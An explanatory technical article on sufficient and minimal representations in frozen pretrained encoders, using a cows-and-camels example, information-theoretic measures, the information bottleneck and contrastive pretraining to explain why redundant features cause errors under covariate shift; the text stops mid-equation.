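# Sufficient and minimal representations: how redundant information in pretrained encoders leads to errors on new populations

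## What is a frozen pretrained encoder, and what is covariate shift?

A pretrained encoder is a neural network, already trained on a very large collection of data, that turns an input such as a photograph, a text or a medical recording into a list of numbers that describe it. People who need a classifier for their own task often leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small model on these numbers. Suppose a user builds a classifier this way to tell cows from camels, using labelled photographs in which nine in ten cows stand on grass and nine in ten camels stand on sand. The encoder's numbers describe both the animal's shape and the ground. The classifier does well on more photographs from the same source, but when the user tries it on photographs of cows on a beach, it labels most of them camels.

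*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used this example as a thought experiment about a network that classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed the failure in a commercial image-tagging service. For a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture, the service's top tag was "cow", with 99% confidence. For one photograph of a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another the closest tag was "mammal".

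Beery and her co-authors then measured the effect with camera traps, which take pictures when they detect an animal's heat or motion. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from those locations and 41.04% of those from nine new locations, although the mix of species was similar. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the background was probably not the whole cause. Because they retrained the whole network, these figures show how much worse image recognition in general can get at new locations, but they do not measure the performance of frozen encoders.

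### Encoders and heads

Write X for the input and Y for the label. The encoder is a function f that maps X to a vector Z = f(X), the representation, and the numbers in Z are the features. The head is the small model that predicts Y from Z. Most heads are linear: they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify retinal images, uses a typical one. For an image x it computes

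z = f(x), ℓ = w·z + b, s = σ(ℓ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that s can serve as the probability of the positive class. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its own weights no longer change.

Training a linear head on a frozen encoder is called linear probing. It is a standard way to test image encoders, and *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder's weights together with the head. Linear probing doesn't change Z, so if some of the numbers in Z describe the ground, the most training can do is give them little weight.

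*DINOv3* is a good example of a current encoder. At Meta, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained this image encoder, which has 7 billion weights, without human labels. They then trained smaller networks to reproduce its features. They wanted one frozen encoder to serve many tasks, because a single pass of an image through it then supplies the features for all of them.

Frozen encoders appeal to most users because labels and computing time are scarce. Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, took a DINOv3 encoder with 86 million weights, which gives 768 numbers per image, and trained a head to sort underwater photographs into 20 categories. With 13 labelled images per category, 260 in all, the head reached a macro F1 of 81.8%. (Macro F1 is an accuracy score averaged over categories,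 so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.) The best published network for this dataset, fine-tuned on all 6,559 training images, scored 88.9%; the frozen encoder with all the labels scored 91.5%. The job took under 27 minutes on a laptop. Rost and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning would take around 14 hours on a data-centre processor, extrapolating from a different dataset. They also point out that the comparison is uneven, since DINOv3 was pretrained on roughly a thousand times as many images as the rival network. But users don't have to do that pretraining themselves, and they need to run the encoder only once per image. In the skin-lesion experiments of *Do Segmentation Encoders Learn Diagnostic Representations?* (2026), every trial of the head's settings reused the same stored features.

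Freezing can also be the more accurate choice when the test data differ from the training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on ten datasets built to test this. On data like the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85% and linear probing 83%. On the shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%, so linear probing did better but still lost 17 points. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than those of other inputs, so the head no longer fits the others. Freezing can lose its advantage if the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small. Still, skipping fine-tuning does not by itself explain the cow classifier's failure.

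### Measuring information in bits

To say that Z describes the ground as well as the animal is rather loose, and information theory supplies a measure. The entropy of a variable A is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

with the sum running over the values a that A can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(A|B) = H(A,B) − H(B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that B brings:

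I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

It is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a further variable C:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

*Anatomy of a Bit* (James, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2011) gives an example with two fair coins, A and B, tossed independently, and a variable C that indicates whether they landed differently. Knowing A doesn't help predict B, so I(A;B) = 0. But knowing C alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about B, and also knowing A removes it, so I(A;B|C) = 1 bit.

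How much information a feature adds about the label therefore depends on what else is known, and extra knowledge can lower that amount as well as raise it. Take equal numbers of cows and camels in the proportions above. The ground alone carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label. If the animal's shape determines the label, the ground adds nothing once the shape is known. Similarly, a representation Z is formally "sufficient" when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means that Z keeps all the information the input X has about the label Y.

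Mutual information measures the strength of a relation, not its direction. If 90% of cows stood on sand and 90% of camels stood on grass, the ground would still provide 0.53 bits of information about the label, but a head that had learned "grass means cow" would be wrong 90% of the time.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Covariate shift occurs when a classifier is used on a new population where the distribution of inputs P(X) is different but P(Y|X), the probability of each label for a given input, is the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) gives a medical example, in which a model predicts cholesterol from blood pressure but is trained only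 on people who complained of chest pain. At any given blood pressure, these people have higher cholesterol than the general public, so the model's predictions for the public are too high.

Federici and colleagues put both kinds of shift into one equation. Let T record which population a case comes from, the training population or the new one. Then

I(XY;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

The left side is the whole shift, measured as the number of bits that an input and its label together provide about which population the case came from. I(X;T) is the covariate shift, the information in the input alone. I(Y;T|X) is the concept shift, the information the label adds once the input is known. The equation holds for any two populations because it is an instance of the chain rule for mutual information.

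In the cows and camels example, suppose each photograph contains only a shape and a background, and the shape determines the label. The new population reverses the old proportions, so nine cows in ten stand on sand and nine camels in ten on grass. If the two populations are mixed in equal parts, a photograph of a cow on sand comes from the new population with probability 0.9. For every other combination of shape and background, one of the two populations also has probability 0.9, so I(X;T) is 0.53 bits. Learning the label as well doesn't change these probabilities, because the shape already determines it. So I(Y;T|X) = 0, and the whole shift is covariate shift.

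Concept shift makes some error unavoidable. Federici and colleagues proved that for any predictor, the error in training plus the error in the new population is at least I(Y;T|X)/(1 − α). Here α is the share of the smaller population, and "error" means the divergence between the true and the predicted label probabilities. Under pure covariate shift this lower limit is zero, and a single rule can be right in both populations. The common remedy for covariate shift assumes that one rule can fit both, and weights each training case by the ratio of its probability in the new population to its probability in the old. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces this method to Shimodaira in 2000.

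Reweighting cannot help with cases that the training population does not contain. The support of a population is the set of values that occur in it with positive probability (for continuous data, the points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability). If no camel in the training population ever stood on grass, a camel on grass lies outside the training support, and the training distribution does not determine P(Y|X) there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) showed that the usual measures of concept shift then have no definite value, whether X stands for raw inputs or for an encoder's features. The claim that the labelling rule is unchanged becomes an assumption about the world, for instance that a camel is a camel wherever it stands, and no amount of training data can confirm it. The textbook's cartoons appear to lie outside the training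 support, but the classifier also failed on cows on the beach, which lie inside it because one training cow in ten stood on sand.

### Core features, spurious features and the worst group

The animal's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label holds in every population considered. The ground is a spurious feature because it goes with the label in the training population but not in all the others. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction by splitting the input into a core part, for which P(feature|label) is the same in training and test, and a spurious part, for which it differs. But a head predicts the label from the features, and P(label|feature) can change even when P(feature|label) stays the same. If cows become rarer, an animal with an ambiguous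 outline is more likely to be a camel than before, even though cows look the same as they always did.

Whether a relation is "spurious" depends on the populations one cares about. In the training photographs, the ground does carry half a bit of information about the label, and it is a good clue for a user who will only ever photograph alpine pastures and deserts. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. Comparing the two sets shows that the relation varies, but pooling and shuffling them, as is common practice, hides that variation.

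Average accuracy can hide a reliance on spurious features, because cases where those features mislead are rare in data like the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore group the cases by each combination of label and spurious feature value, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Their best-known test is Waterbirds, for which they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network that they fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. A group as small as those 56 images can have an error rate of 40% and lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

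In the cow and camel example, the animal's shape determines the label on any ground, so P(Y|X) does not change. The features Z include the shape, so they lose no information about the label. A head that gave weight to the shape and none to the ground would be right both in the pasture and on the beach. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) remarks that researchers often use this example to motivate new training methods but have offered little formal explanation of why ordinary training fails in this way. Since Z contains everything the head needs, the explanation has to involve what else Z contains.

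## What makes a representation sufficient, and what makes it minimal?

The terms "sufficient" and "minimal" come from an older problem in statistics, how to summarize data without losing anything that matters. A sufficient summary keeps all the information one needs, and a minimal sufficient summary keeps nothing more.

### Fisher's sufficient statistic

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin three times to learn its unknown probability p of landing heads. A statistic is any quantity one can compute from the data, such as the number of heads k. A particular sequence with k heads has probability

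pᵏ(1 − p)³⁻ᵏ,

which depends on the sequence only through k. For someone who knows k, the order of the tosses is no further help. If k = 1, the head came first, second or third with probability 1/3 each, whatever p is. Ronald Fisher introduced the term "sufficient" for such a statistic around 1920. Formally, a statistic is sufficient for p if the distribution of the data, given the statistic, does not depend on p.

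The full record of the tosses is also sufficient, and so is k together with the result of the first toss. The record has eight possible values, the pair has six, and k has four. Of the three, only k is minimal, because one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic.

For prediction, the label Y takes the place of the unknown p, and a single input X takes the place of the data. The condition for a sufficient Z is then the one given earlier,

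I(X;Y|Z) = 0,

which amounts to P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X) for every input that can occur, or to I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). A sufficient Z is minimal if, for every other sufficient representation S, there is a function g with Z = g(S). *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, gives both definitions in this form. One thing has changed from Fisher's problem, as Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, points out. Fisher's statistic has to work for a whole family of distributions, one for each p, while here there is a single joint distribution of X and Y.

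The label probabilities P(Y|X) are always a minimal representation. They are sufficient, and they can be computed from every other sufficient representation S, as minimality requires, because P(Y|S) = P(Y|X). With two labels, they reduce to a single number per input. Any other minimal representation contains the same information in a different form.

### Two features

Two features, each equal to +1 or −1, are enough to show the difference between sufficient and minimal representations. The core feature c is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. The background feature b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The input is X = (c, b) and the label is Y = c. For now, c and b are independent and both values of each are equally likely, so X carries 2 bits.

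| Representation Z | Bits Z holds about X | Bits about Y lost | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, b) | 2 | 0 | yes | no |
| c | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| (c, c, c) | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| c + b/2 | 2 | 0 | yes | no |
| b | 1 | 1 | no | no |

The second bit in (c, b) is redundant information, meaning information about X that a sufficient Z contains but that isn't needed to predict Y. It doesn't duplicate c, since knowing c doesn't help in guessing b.

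Minimality depends on how much information the features hold together, not on how many features there are. Three copies of c are minimal because they hold 1 bit between them. The single number c + b/2 is not minimal, because it takes four values (1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5), which identify the background as well as the animal. A head can still classify perfectly from the sign of this number, but there is no separate background feature that it could leave out.

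### Sufficient for which label, and under which loss?

If a second user wants to classify the ground instead, so that Y = b, c is redundant and b is minimal. For someone who needs both labels, (c, b) is minimal. An encoder like DINOv3, which is meant to serve many tasks, can therefore hold much information that is redundant for each of them.

The label may not exist when the encoder is trained. In contrastive learning, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from a definition in which the second copy serves as the label, and notes that a representation that is minimal in this sense may still include information irrelevant to the later task. For example, if both copies show the grass, the grass in one helps to predict the other, so a minimal representation keeps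 it.

Whether a representation is sufficient also depends on the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong or poor prediction. Sevetlidis gives the example of two inputs for which P(Y=1|x) is 0.55 and 0.95. Under zero-one loss, the head predicts a label, and the loss is 1 if the label is wrong. The best prediction is Y = 1 for both inputs, so a representation can merge them, that is, give them the same value, without increasing the expected loss. Under log loss, the head outputs probabilities, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. If the two inputs are equally common and the representation merges them, the head's best output is 0.75 for both, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. If the representation kept them separate, the average loss could be as low as 0.64 bits.

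Sevetlidis turns this into a general definition. The best prediction for an input is the one with the lowest expected loss, and inputs with the same best prediction form a group. This grouping is called the Bayes quotient. A representation is "Bayes-sufficient" if a head can compute the best prediction from it, which means it never merges inputs from different groups. It is "Bayes-minimal" if it also doesn't distinguish between inputs in the same group. The groups for common losses are as follows.

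| Loss | Best prediction for an input x | A minimal representation merges inputs with the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | the most probable label | most probable label |
| Squared loss | the mean of Y given x | conditional mean |
| Brier loss, two labels (squared error of a probability) | P(Y=1 given x) | probability of Y=1 |
| Log loss, finitely many labels | the probabilities of all labels given x | label probabilities |
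| Any strictly proper scoring rule (one that only the true distribution minimizes) | the whole distribution of Y given x | distribution of Y |

In the table, I(X;Y|Z) = 0 is the condition for sufficiency under log loss. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows that the lowest log loss a head can achieve rises by exactly I(X;Y|Z) when its input is Z instead of X. In the example above, that increase was 0.17 bits. A representation that meets this condition is also sufficient for any other loss, but it may keep more information than zero-one loss requires. When Y = c, the label probabilities are always 0 or 1, so c is minimal under every loss in the table.

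Nikolaou also proves that a sufficient representation must hold at least as many bits about X as the entropy of the best prediction. In one example, the input consists of a number from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits, 19 bits in all. The label depends on whether the number is at least 4, but noise flips it with probability 0.2 if the number is even and 0.1 if it is odd. Zero-one loss requires only 1 bit. Log loss requires 2, because the best prediction also depends on whether the number is even. An encoder that passed on the whole input would therefore carry 18 redundant bits under zero-one loss and 17 under log loss.

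When two predictions are equally good for some input, there may be no minimal representation in the strict sense. Suppose P(Y=1|x) is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three inputs. Under zero-one loss, either label is equally good for the middle input, so a sufficient representation can merge it with the first input or with the last. A minimal representation would have to be computable from each of these alone, but only a constant is, and a constant is not sufficient because it merges the first input with the last. Sevetlidis therefore defines the quotient only for cases where the best prediction is almost always unique.

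Redundant information doesn't make the best possible prediction worse, because a sufficiently flexible head with unlimited data can ignore it. With limited data, it can make predictions slightly worse, an effect Sevetlidis measured in a simulation. The label probability depended on a feature with two values and another with five, and a third feature with seven values was irrelevant. Heads trained on 10,000 examples reached a log loss of 0.5043 (in natural-log units) from the two relevant features and 0.5073 from all three, against an ideal of 0.5038 in both cases. With the irrelevant feature included, the head had to estimate 70 probabilities instead of 10. The difference in log loss is about as large as the uncertainty Sevetlidis reports, and it arises without any change in population.

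### Species information in encoders trained on families

Nobody knows P(Y|X) for real images, so sufficiency and minimality can't be verified exactly. Sevetlidis used biological classification as a stand-in. Each species belongs to one genus and each genus to one family, so an encoder that only has to recognize families doesn't obviously need to distinguish between species in the same family.

The photographs came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures, and covered 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images per species. Sevetlidis trained copies of ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, to recognize families, genera or species. The "wide" versions output 512 features and the "bottleneck" versions 64. He then froze each encoder and trained linear heads on its features to predict family, genus and species. The table gives the heads' accuracy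 on new images, averaged over five runs.

| Encoder | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, wide | 20.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Pretrained only | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| Trained on families, bottleneck | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Trained on families, wide | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained on genera, wide | 77.2% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Trained on species, bottleneck | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |
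| Trained on species, wide | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |

A representation that recorded the family perfectly and nothing else would allow a species accuracy of only 14%, because the head could at best predict one species per family, which would be correct for 40 of the 277 species. The wide family encoder allowed 42.9%, close to the pretrained network's 46.2%, so most of the species information was probably present before the training on families, which did little to remove it. The bottleneck removed more without making the families harder to recognize, but even its 64 features held much more information about species than the family alone provides.

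When Sevetlidis supplied the true family, so that the head only had to choose among that family's species, accuracy was 49.8% for the wide family encoder, 36.6% for the bottleneck and 62.5% for the wide species encoder.

These figures are evidence of information beyond the family label, but they do not measure redundancy exactly. A linear head may miss information that a more flexible head would find, so the true surplus could be larger. But some of the species information may be useful for the family task. If one species is easily mistaken for a member of another family, a head that recognizes it can lower its log loss by making a less confident prediction.

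### The same representation in another population

So far c and b have been independent. Now let b equal c in nine cases out of ten, as in the photographs of cows and camels. All four combinations still occur and c still determines the label, so c remains minimal. The pair (c, b) now holds only 1.47 bits, of which 0.47 are redundant. A head trained on (c, b) may still use b, even though c is minimal.

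If b always equals c, only two of the four inputs occur. Then b alone is both sufficient and minimal, because b and c are the same variable on these inputs. An encoder that describes the ground therefore satisfies both definitions as well as one that describes the animal.

In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) analysed this dependence by comparing the training population with an ideal one in which every label occurs equally often with every value of the spurious features. They prove that if P(Y|X) is the same in both, then on the training inputs the minimal representation for the training population is a function of the minimal one for the ideal population. If the two populations also have the same support, the representation that is minimal for the training population is also minimal for the ideal one. But if some inputs never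 occur in training, that representation may lack information needed to predict labels in the ideal population, or it may contain a spurious feature instead of the core one.

They illustrated both problems with an artificial task. A network reads a string made of three to six blocks of letters, each with a number from 1 to 10 before and after it. A block's value is the second number minus the first, or zero if the difference is negative, and the label is the last digit of the total. In one version, every training string contained a block that had a special sequence of letters and whose value always equalled the label. The network scored 100% on new strings of the same kind and 10.26% on strings without this regularity, about the same as guessing among ten digits. In the other version, the last block always had a positive difference in training, so the network never had to learn when that block's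 value is zero. Its accuracy fell from 99.93% to 14.68% on strings where the last difference was zero or negative.

The theorem is about which representations are minimal, and it doesn't establish which ones training will find.

### A causal definition

If the ground and the animal always go together in the data, then only an assumption from outside the data can single out the ground as the wrong feature to use. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, bring in causation. They assume that annotators label each image by looking at it, so that the image causes the label, and ask what the label would be if someone edited the image. Let Y(Z=z) be the label after an edit that gives the representation the value z. For an image with representation z and label y, they define two scores:

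non-spuriousness = P(Y(Z=z) = y | Z≠z, Y≠y),

efficiency = P(Y(Z≠z) ≠ y | Z=z, Y=y).

Non-spuriousness is the "probability of sufficiency", computer scientist Judea Pearl's term for the chance that adding a feature to an image that lacks both it and the label will produce the label. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes it a picture of a dog, but adding grass does not. Efficiency is Pearl's "probability of necessity", the chance that removing the feature will remove the label.

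In the two-feature example with c and b independent, suppose that editing one feature doesn't change the other. Then c scores 1 for both non-spuriousness and efficiency, and b scores 0 for both. The pair (c, b) scores 1 for non-spuriousness but 2/3 for efficiency, because if an image has c = b = +1 and we replace the pair at random with one of the other three combinations, the label changes in two cases out of three. The causal and information-theoretic definitions agree here that (c, b) is sufficient but not minimal.

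The information-theoretic and causal criteria give different results when b always equals c. Both features are then minimal in the information-theoretic sense, but changing a camel's background to grass would not make the animal a cow, so the causal scores for b remain 0.

A feature can also be a sufficient cause of a label without being a sufficient statistic for it. Wang and Jordan mention pictures of dogs facing away from the camera, which annotators still label as dogs. Adding a dog's face is always enough to produce the label, but a representation that records only whether a face is visible does not distinguish these pictures from pictures with no dog, so I(X;Y|Z) > 0.

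Information theory can fail to distinguish a minimal feature from one with an unnecessary requirement. Wang and Jordan consider a feature that is present when an image shows both a dog's face and four legs. If every dog in the data has four legs, this feature has the same value as "dog's face" on every image, so the two are equivalent in information theory. But if someone edits out one leg, the combined feature disappears while the dog remains, so the combined feature is causally inefficient.

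The causal definition is closer to what someone concerned about new populations needs, but it is harder to apply. Wang and Jordan accept that with two labels the conditional mean E[Y|X] would be the ideal representation if it were known. But real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and the data do not determine E[Y|X] outside that part. They therefore restrict their algorithm to representations whose causal scores it can bound from the data. When a core feature and a spurious feature are perfectly correlated, the algorithm captures neither.

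The scores also depend on the population. A dog's face is necessary for the label if every picture without one shows no dog, but not if most of the dogs without a visible face are facing away. Wang and Jordan say that their definitions do not guarantee better predictions under covariate shift.

### Other meanings of "redundant"

The background b in the pair (c, b) is redundant in the sense that it isn't needed to predict Y. Zhou and colleagues instead call additional features redundant only if they can be computed from the minimal ones, which for a feature T′ and a minimal representation T means H(T′|T) = 0. If H(T′|T) > 0 in the ideal population, they call the features spurious. By their definitions, a second copy of c is redundant and b is spurious. They would also call a detail spurious if it had no relation to the label in any population, such as a random speck of dust on the lens. Under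 a narrower definition, a spurious feature must be associated with the label in training, so the speck of dust is redundant in the first sense but not spurious.

In work that combines several kinds of data, such as images and captions, "redundancy" can describe the inputs themselves. *RePercENT* (2026) defines "multi-view redundancy" as the case where each kind of data is nearly enough for the task on its own, so the others add little.

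In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) use "diffused redundancy" to mean that a network repeats its features across many neurons. They took the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, picked 20% of its neurons at random and trained a linear head on them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this head came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. How many neurons one can drop depends on the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, they could drop 90% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for a dataset with 102 kinds of flower.

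A representation can repeat information in this way and still be minimal, as in the example with three copies of c. Discarding neurons at random is also an unreliable way to remove redundant information in the sense of b. Nanda and colleagues found that a large enough random subset of neurons closely resembles the full layer, so if the full layer contains information about the ground, the subset probably does too.

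## Why does a pretrained encoder keep more than a task needs?

Training removes redundant information from a representation only if some part of training penalises it. The standard objective with such a penalty is the information bottleneck, which rewards information about the label and penalises information about the input. Most pretraining uses other objectives, which do not use the user's label.

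### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out to define the "relevant" information in a signal. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and loses nothing about the words. But it does lose the voice, so it is a poor summary for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Their solution is to name a second variable Y, such as the words or the speaker, and to count information as relevant if it is information about Y. They then look for a summary Z that minimises

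I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term, the rate, is the number of bits Z holds about the input. The second is the number of bits Z holds about the label, and the weight β is how many bits of rate one bit about the label is worth. Z can never hold more bits about the label than about the input, so if β is 1 or less, no summary does better than a constant, as *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) points out. As β grows without limit, the rate stops mattering and Z = X is as good as any other choice.

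In the two-feature example, where c and b are independent and Y = c, a constant scores 0, c scores 1 − β, and the pair (c, b) scores 2 − β. Lower scores are better, so c is the best choice for every β above 1. The pair scores one bit higher than c because it also keeps b, which is redundant.

Noisy labels force a trade-off between keeping information about the label and lowering the rate. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) gives an example with two inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is their product, flipped by noise 10% of the time. The product is a minimal sufficient representation, but for any finite β above 1.56, the best Z is the product with some extra random flips, which lower the rate but lose a little information about the label.

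Tishby and his co-authors also derived the form of the best encoder:

P(z|x) ∝ P(z) exp(−β D[P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|z)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Two inputs tend to share a value of Z if their label probabilities are similar, however different they look. With a larger β, the probabilities have to be closer.

### Minimality and nuisances

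Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, connected this objective to the hope that a network will ignore irrelevant changes in its input. They define a nuisance N as any variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, so that I(Y;N) = 0. For a sufficient Z they prove that

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

Z depends on the label Y and the nuisance N only through X, so I(Z;X) is at least I(Z;Y,N). By the chain rule, I(Z;Y,N) equals I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Because Y and N are independent, I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which equals I(X;Y) when Z is sufficient. Rearranging gives the bound I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

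The surplus in the representation Z is the information it contains about the input beyond what it contains about the label, measured in bits. If there is no surplus, Z contains no information about any nuisance. Achille and Soatto also prove that, conversely, there is always some nuisance about which Z contains the whole surplus, except for at most H(Y|X) bits. This exception is zero when the input determines the label.

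When c and b are independent, the ground is a nuisance, and the pair (c, b) has a surplus of 1 bit, all of it about the ground. But in the photographs, 90% of cows and 90% of camels stand on their usual ground, so the ground carries 0.53 bits about the label and is no longer a nuisance by this definition. The nuisance is now whether the animal is on its usual ground, which is independent of the label because the proportion is the same for both animals. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, equal to the surplus in (c, b). The minimal representation c contains no information about this nuisance, but it still contains 0.53 bits about the ground because cows usually stand on grass.

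Achille and Soatto add that a network's design can promote minimality without an explicit penalty. Narrow layers and random noise limit the information that passes through. In a plain stack of layers, the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances, provided it is still sufficient.

### What survives when the encoder is frozen

All of this assumes that the encoder was trained on the label the user wants to predict. A pretrained encoder learned to predict something else, such as a hidden part of an image or the next word of a text. If its representation is minimal for that target, it ignores the target's nuisances, one of which may be what the user wants to predict. It may also keep information that the pretraining target required but that is a nuisance for the user's task.

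The head cannot repair an omission. Whatever it computes from Z, the result holds no more information about the label than Z does. It can give the ground a weight of zero, but it cannot recover a detail that the encoder dropped. Tavakoli and Bose express this as an equation, which for a head applied directly to frozen features reads

log loss of the head − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y|Z) + mismatch.

The left side is the head's loss beyond the unavoidable minimum. I(X;Y|Z) is the information about the label that the encoder lost, and freezing the encoder holds this term constant. The mismatch is the average divergence between the true label probabilities given Z and the head's predictions, and better training of the head can reduce it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes the same division for language models, with the next word or word fragment as the label. Redundant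 information has no term of its own in this equation, so any harm it does must come through the mismatch.

Someone who builds an encoder for unknown tasks therefore has good reason to keep a lot of information. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) studies the choice of what to keep in a model where the input varies along d independent directions and the representation can hold only R bits. A "generalist" representation, designed to preserve the whole input, uses R/d bits for each direction. A "specialist" representation, designed to preserve only k directions, uses R/k bits for each of those. With 16 bits, 16 directions and a specialist that preserves 4 of them, the generalist uses 1 bit per direction and the specialist uses 4 bits for each of its four. For a user whose task depends only on those four directions, 12 of the generalist's 16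 bits are redundant.

Stiles and Wornell prove that the specialist gives the lower loss on the user's tasks when the budget is small and the generalist when it is large. The proof assumes that the specialist's directions are more relevant to those tasks than the average direction but omit something the tasks need. Similar crossovers also appeared with frozen features of CelebA, a collection of face photographs. An encoder that outputs hundreds of numbers per image is presumably nearer the large-budget end, where keeping information that most users will not need lowers the loss.

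Ordinary supervised training does not explicitly remove the surplus either, because it minimizes the usual log loss without a penalty on I(Z;X). The bottleneck objective adds that penalty, as Achille and Soatto note.

### Contrastive pretraining step by step

Contrastive learning makes it possible to say in more detail what pretraining keeps. The procedure starts with a batch of unlabelled images. A program makes two altered copies, or views, of each one, typically by cropping, flipping and changing the colours at random. The encoder and a small extra network turn each view into a vector. Training then adjusts the weights so that the two views of one image get similar vectors and views of different images get dissimilar ones. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual loss, InfoNCE, as

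−log [ exp(s(h,h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(h,h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(h,h⁻)/τ) ) ].

Here h and h⁺ are the vectors of two views of the same image, the sum runs over the vectors h⁻ of other images, s measures similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With three other images and τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.47 if the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs 0.1. If all four similarities are equal, the loss is 1.39, the same as for a random guess among four.

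A feature lowers this loss if it is the same in both views of an image and differs between images. Random flips make it useless to record which way a cow is facing, and random colour changes make exact shades unreliable. The texture of grass usually survives all three alterations and helps to tell a pasture photograph from a desert one, so keeping it tends to lower the loss.

In *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) describe the two views as supervising each other, with the second view, v₂, serving as the label for the first, v₁. A representation z₁ of the first view is sufficient if I(z₁;v₂) = I(v₁;v₂), and the minimal sufficient one contains only what the views share. Training raises I(z₁;z₂), where z₂ is the representation of the second view, towards its upper bound, I(v₁;v₂). Training doesn't reward information that only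 one view contains, so Wang, Guo and colleagues expect the learned representation to be close to minimal.

A representation that is minimal for the other view can still contain more than a task needs. Suppose an image has three independent features of 1 bit each: the animal's shape, the ground and the colour of an ear tag. If cropping leaves the tag visible in only one view, the views share only shape and ground, and a minimal representation keeps just those 2 bits. The ground bit is redundant for a user who classifies animals, and a user who wants the tag's colour can't recover it from the representation.

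Wang and colleagues analysed the second kind of failure. For a task T they prove that

I(v₁;T) = I(z₁;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂)

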